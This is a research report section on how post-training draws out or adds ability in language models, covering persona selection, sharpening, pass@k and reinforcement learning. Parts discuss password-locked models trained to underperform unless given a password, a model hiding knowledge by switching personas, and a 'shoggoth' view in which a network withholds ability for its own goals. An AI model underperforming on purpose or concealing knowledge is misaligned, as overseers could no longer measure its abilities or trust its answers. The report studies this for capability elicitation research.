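In the persona experiments, chat models usually did about as well with no persona as with any expert one. Post-training may have brought them to that level by selecting a stronger author whom the base model could already imitate, or by adding ability that the base model lacked. A superintelligent predictor would write like the best persona it had learned to simulate if post-training only selected an author, but it could write better than that persona if post-training added ability.

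The earlier example with novices, competent writers and experts illustrates pure selection. Suppose a developer trains the predictor on correct replies by one character, the Assistant, and the training works exactly like Bayes' rule. Each correct reply is then evidence about which group the Assistant belongs to.

| Correct replies in training | Probability that the Assistant is an expert | Right answers on a new question |
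|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 58.5% | 80.4% |
| 10 | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 95.0% |

Another million correct replies would not take the predictor past the experts' 95%. Pure selection should therefore work quickly and then stop.

Post-training can also lower the level of ability. Marks and colleagues mention a model that, after being trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states. They explain that the old names made a nineteenth-century author more likely. The model presumably still contained the modern number, but its new persona came from a time when there were fewer states.

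### Models trained to act weak

How a model selects the ability level it writes at is hard to study in ordinary models, because nobody knows which abilities they have. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues therefore hid abilities on purpose. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one, Pythia-1B, had 1 billion. Without the password, the locked model was much like a capable predictor writing as a novice.

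The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by training the model further, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, training repeatedly on a single good example often restored most of it. The ability must already have been there, since one correct program can't teach a model to program. Recovering it on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

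Training on examples from one subject also restored performance in others, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked each subject with a different password. This would make sense if the examples changed something general, like the kind of author the model was imitating. However, examples from a subject that had not been locked restored little performance.

Weak demonstrations worked less well. When they came from Llama-7B, an older model that made many mistakes, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far worse than it was with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't bring it up to that level. This is a problem for eliciting superhuman work from a superintelligent predictor, because people can only give it demonstrations at the human level or below. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point about models whose hidden abilities exceed those of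 the people demonstrating the task.

Training with rewards doesn't require good examples, only that somebody can recognise a correct answer. In one method, the researchers sampled answers from the locked model, kept the best ones, trained the model on them and repeated the process. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked poorly on the maths problems, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

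These experiments show that a little training can reveal a stronger author if the model contains one, but they don't show that ordinary post-training does this. The lock was also unusually easy to undo, probably because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong model for the tasks they tested. In a separate experiment, tiny networks that had learned the locked behaviour from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. A base model that has imitated weak authors throughout pre-training is more like the networks that learned the behaviour from the start.

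### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain about. It requires neither examples nor a judge. They point out that a model can't gain information by training on its own output, so any improvement must come from knowledge that was already in the model but hard to get at. Calculating the probability of a finished solution is easy, but finding the most probable solution can be extremely hard. A model may therefore assign a good solution a higher probability than any alternative and still usually write something else.

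The arithmetic is simple when there are only six solutions. Suppose the model writes a correct solution 40% of the time and each of five wrong ones 12% of the time. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them gives

0.40⁴ / (0.40⁴ + 5 × 0.12⁴) = 0.0256 / 0.0266 ≈ 0.96

so the sharpened model is right about 96% of the time. It has learned nothing new, and as with the vote of chess players, the method would fail if one wrong solution were more common than the correct one.

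Sharpening also acts on whole texts, so it may not favour the most common answer. Suppose the correct answer appears in 40 differently worded solutions, each with a probability of 1%. One wrong solution is a stock text with a probability of 5%, and the remaining 55% is split among other wrong solutions at 1% each. Raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling makes the stock text dominate, and the model's accuracy falls from 40% to about 6%.

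In practice, more probable solutions tend to be better. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning they could get this way. They sampled from the "power distribution", which raises the probability of each whole text to a power, usually the fourth. Sampling at a low temperature instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin with algebra, which has a probability of 40% and leads to one solution, or with a diagram, which has a probability of 60% and leads to one of two solutions, each with an overall probability of 30%. At a temperature of 0.25, the model begins with a diagram about 84% of the time because that first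 step is more likely. Under the power distribution, it begins with algebra about 61% of the time because algebra leads to the single most probable solution.

Sampling from the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, favouring the more probable. On maths problems, this used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that its developers had specialised for maths. The reinforcement learning used other problems from the same collection as the maths test.

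| Method | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power distribution | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

A low temperature alone gave two-thirds of the improvement in maths that reinforcement learning did, and the power distribution gave 87%. Much of the apparent gain in skill was therefore available from the base model without further training. Karan and Du also report that, for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the power distribution beat reinforcement learning in programming by almost 60 percentage points. That comparison is less informative, because the model had already been post-trained and the extra reinforcement learning made its programming worse. *Power-SMC*, a 2026 paper, reports a version of the method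 that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

The result doesn't seem to hold for harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried power sampling on problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school pupils. Their base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 9.58% of the 2024 problems with power sampling, 10.00% with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and 16.67% with greedy decoding. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 23.13%. Very probable text can also be very bad. Power sampling nearly doubled the share of responses that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%.

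Even perfect sharpening would have the same limit as the vote in chess. It wouldn't produce an answer that a superintelligent predictor could work out but hardly any of the implied authors would give.

### Counting successes over many attempts

If post-training only makes good solutions more frequent, the base model should also find them when it has enough attempts. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

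pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 256 attempts include a success about 99% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can help a model solve more problems when it gets one attempt at each, but fewer when it gets many. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems on 2% of attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise that rate to 90% on 70 of the problems but lower it to 0.01% on the other 30.

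| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with one attempt | 2% | 63% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | 99% | 71% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared several open models before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base versions caught up and then overtook them on all the maths tests. On Minerva, one of these tests, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The coding and image tests showed the same trend, although most of the starting models there had already had some post-training.

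Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning on five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained version on four of six. The samples are small, but guessing is an inadequate explanation when these results are combined with the programming results, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

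Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in their base models. They also found little difference between six reinforcement learning algorithms. With each one, the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. If this is right, the base models had a lot of ability that reinforcement learning failed to bring out.

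Calling a solution "present" requires care, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability and, with enough attempts, would write a proof of anything provable. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are within practical reach. But a solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is little use to someone who can't recognise it. The model counts as having the ability when a reliable check is available, but the solution is still close to absent from what the predictor writes.

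### A few words that matter

Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for where in a solution reinforcement learning makes a difference. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. They inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. The base model generated the other 96% or so of the tokens.

| How the solution was written | Problems solved in one attempt | Share of the improvement recovered |
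|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, first word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model habitually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered about a third of the improvement from training. The word contains no mathematics, so that part of the improvement can't have been new mathematical skill. Like the opening line in the worked example at the start of the report, it may have made a careful author more likely. It may also have just got the base model to start on the problem, since the base model sometimes continued the formatting of the prompt instead.

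The 90.5% figure is easier to misread because the 4% of tokens taken from the trained model amounted to about 250 per response, given an average length of 6,217. These were at places where the two models disagreed, so they could have contained ability that the base model lacked. Using the base model's own top choices at the same places recovered much less, so making its output less random there wasn't enough.

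With 256 attempts, the mixed procedure solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The base model's contribution seems to have kept some variety that reinforcement learning had removed. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe something similar for sharpening, where the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens. In both cases, a solution seems to depend heavily on a few decisions. It is unclear how often the base model could make the right ones by itself.

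### When reinforcement learning goes further

Other researchers have found problems on which the base model doesn't catch up. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial case in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, so they would know exactly what the model had seen before reinforcement learning. Their small network learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In pre-training, the network saw only single steps like these.

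Reinforcement learning then rewarded the network for reducing a long string to the right letter. Each solution could use at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems with the usual single steps. With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 such problems, the pre-trained network solved 17.5% of them and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the network reliably solved problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step, and reused them on new problems.

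Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the network to imitate its own successful solutions, which is close to pure selection. The network improved faster at first than with reinforcement learning, but levelled off sooner. Successful solutions sometimes contained invalid steps that happened to do no harm, and the network copied those too. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts, so it could reduce the probability of steps that were more common in them than in successful ones.

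The new shortcuts combined steps the network already knew. With room for longer solutions, the pre-trained network might have solved the same problems one step at a time. Still, combining known steps into a reliable procedure is a large part of what people mean by getting better at mathematics. The shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on one kind of pattern that the training had never required. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, a real language model, the trained version found solutions to logic problems within 16 attempts that the earlier version rarely found within 1,024.

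According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, ProRL argued in 2025 that much longer reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. They also describe a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills in a controlled task. These findings needn't contradict those of Yue and colleagues, who tested particular training runs and left open whether scaling up the training would change the outcome. A training run could mostly select among the base model's existing abilities at first and begin to add new ones later.

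### Evidence that training can add ability

Reinforcement learning can in principle create ability. Marks and colleagues note that randomly initialised networks have become superhuman at chess and Go without learning from human games. These networks had no stronger author for the training to select. It is unclear how much ability reinforcement learning creates when developers post-train a language model that already knows a great deal.

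Training on another model's work can also add ability. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Unlike the versions trained by reward, this one solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts they tried. This is similar to training a chess network on engine evaluations, since the new data raise the level of the best available author. Such training doesn't help with a predictor that is already more capable than every possible teacher.

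Marks and colleagues cite two further studies from 2025. Donoway and colleagues found that small pre-trained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during further training, which suggests that post-training does more than reveal existing abilities. But Guo and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pre-training data, which suggests that post-training can't easily teach every ability.

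One possible explanation is that post-training adds ability most easily when pre-training has already taught the component skills. A model that has read chess games knows something about how pieces move, but it may have no similar knowledge of an unfamiliar cipher. The experiments with rewritten strings give this some support, because the shortcuts that emerged depended on how pre-training had organised the simpler steps. The difference could also come from the training methods or the difficulty of the tasks.

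The two studies therefore don't show what share of post-training is selection overall. That share probably varies with the subject and the amount of training. For school-level maths, sampling alone recovers so much of the improvement that selection looks like the larger part. The evidence is more mixed for harder competition problems, because base models can eventually find many of the solutions but no known sampling method reliably picks them out.

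### The Assistant as a persona

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model, which extends the simulator account to chat models. Under their proposal, post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and a chat model's behaviour should follow largely from the Assistant's traits.

Marks and colleagues say that post-training can do more than choose a ready-made author. It can also change the Assistant's traits and beliefs, and they expect larger training runs to teach more from scratch. They think it is somewhat too strong to treat each training example purely as evidence about the Assistant, as the table at the beginning of this section does. Some internal features appear only after post-training, although in one study they cite, these made up less than 1% of the total.

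Marks and colleagues distinguish between mistakes by their causes, which is the most useful part of their account for the level of ability. When a fictional character says that water boils at 50°C, the writer may have intended the mistake or shared it. They add that the number might serve another purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. A chat model's mistake can likewise come from the Assistant's supposed limits, from the network's real limits, or from something unrelated to simulating the Assistant faithfully.

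Marks and colleagues think that when chat models miscounted the letters in "strawberry", the network itself was probably unable to get the right answer. The experiments with locked models suggest a way to check such cases. If one or two good examples correct a mistake across many unrelated questions, the network probably had the ability but didn't use it when simulating the persona. If hundreds of examples have no effect, it is more likely that the network lacks the ability. The test isn't conclusive, because the locked models needed hundreds of examples for multiple-choice questions that they could already answer.

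### Hiding knowledge by changing persona

A model can also conceal what it knows by simulating a persona who lacks that knowledge, rather than one who lies about it. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about those up to 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up.

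Bob isn't lying, because he doesn't know. A search of the persona's reasoning would find no signs of dishonesty, even though the network as a whole was withholding information. The same could happen with skill. A model might write as an expert on most subjects and as a novice on one, with each persona doing its best. The password-locked models were a deliberate version of this, since they imitated a weaker model whenever the password was missing.

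This raises the question of what does the switching. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether anything besides the persona acts in a chat model, and each view has different implications for ability.

| View | What the network does | What it would mean for the level of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Runs the simulation and has no goals | The level is the Assistant's, within the network's limits |
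| Router | Uses a simple learned mechanism to choose between personas | The level can change with the subject, although no persona intends it |
| Shoggoth (named after a fictional monster) | Has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them | The network could hold back or reveal ability for its own reasons |

They also consider views in between, such as one in which a second human-like persona plays the Assistant as an actor would. They are unsure which view is right and think the available evidence doesn't clearly favour any of them.

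One of their experiments does count against the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was flipping a coin to decide between asking a harmless probability question and asking for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, not speak as the Assistant. It wrote the outcome leading to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about the same probability.

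The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected a prediction about a coin. A network with its own goals could explain this, but Marks and colleagues also suggest that the Assistant's traits might leak into everything the model writes. Competence might leak too, which would be another reason for post-trained models to write too well when playing weak pupils, though the coin experiment didn't test this.

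### Descriptions of earlier AIs

In post-training, the network learns that the Assistant is an AI. Much of what its training text says about AIs describes older chatbots that invented references or failed at simple arithmetic. A very good predictor might infer that the Assistant would make such mistakes too. In that case, a superintelligent network could write at the level of a chatbot from 2023.

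There is evidence that training a model on written descriptions of an assistant can change how the model behaves. Marks and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of it doing so. Training on the statement that Pangolin is bad at algebra might likewise make the model do algebra badly when told to be Pangolin.

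The closest tests with large amounts of pre-training text concern values rather than ability. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added short first-person reflections by an AI with good values to about 10% of the pre-training documents for models with up to 3 billion parameters. After post-training, these models made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the added text. Adding the same reflections only near the end of pre-training did not improve these choices. The models' general abilities stayed roughly the same, but the reflections weren't about how capable the AI was. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which more descriptions of badly behaved AIs in the pre-training text led to a worse-behaved Assistant.

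A similar test for ability would be easy to design. Researchers could train one model with added documents that describe AIs as poor at one kind of problem, and another without them, then give both the same post-training. If the first model did worse on those problems, they could train it on a few correct solutions to see whether it had the ability all along.

Rewards would probably remove much of the effect in maths and programming, because an Assistant that makes a chatbot's typical mistakes would score badly. The effect is more likely to persist in work that nobody can score reliably, such as judging a new scientific theory, where the network has to rely on its estimate of how good an AI's judgement usually is. Newer text describing more capable AIs could gradually raise that estimate, as Marks and colleagues suggest when they discuss how each generation of AI systems influences the next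 through training data.

### Work that no human has written

If a chat model proved a theorem that no person has proved, that would show that a system which began as a text predictor can go beyond all known human text. It would be much weaker evidence about what a pure predictor can do, because several things other than text prediction could have produced the proof.

Reinforcement learning might have added the necessary skill, as it seems to have done with the string-rewriting network. The developers might also have had the model make thousands of attempts and used a program to check them, in which case the result depended on both the model and the checker. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a valid proof on each attempt, it has a more than 99% chance of producing at least one over 5,000 attempts, but someone who asked it for a single proof would almost certainly receive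 a wrong one.

Researchers could learn more by giving the base version of the same model the same problem, number of attempts and checker. If the base model also found a proof, that would show it can exceed the best human author, at least on that problem. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the base model might lack the ability or its prompt might imply an author who wouldn't be expected to succeed.

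The cleanest test would use a base model trained only on human writing, but recent pre-training text includes work by earlier AI systems. A base model from 2026 could therefore write something beyond any human author's ability by imitating an AI that had already done so.
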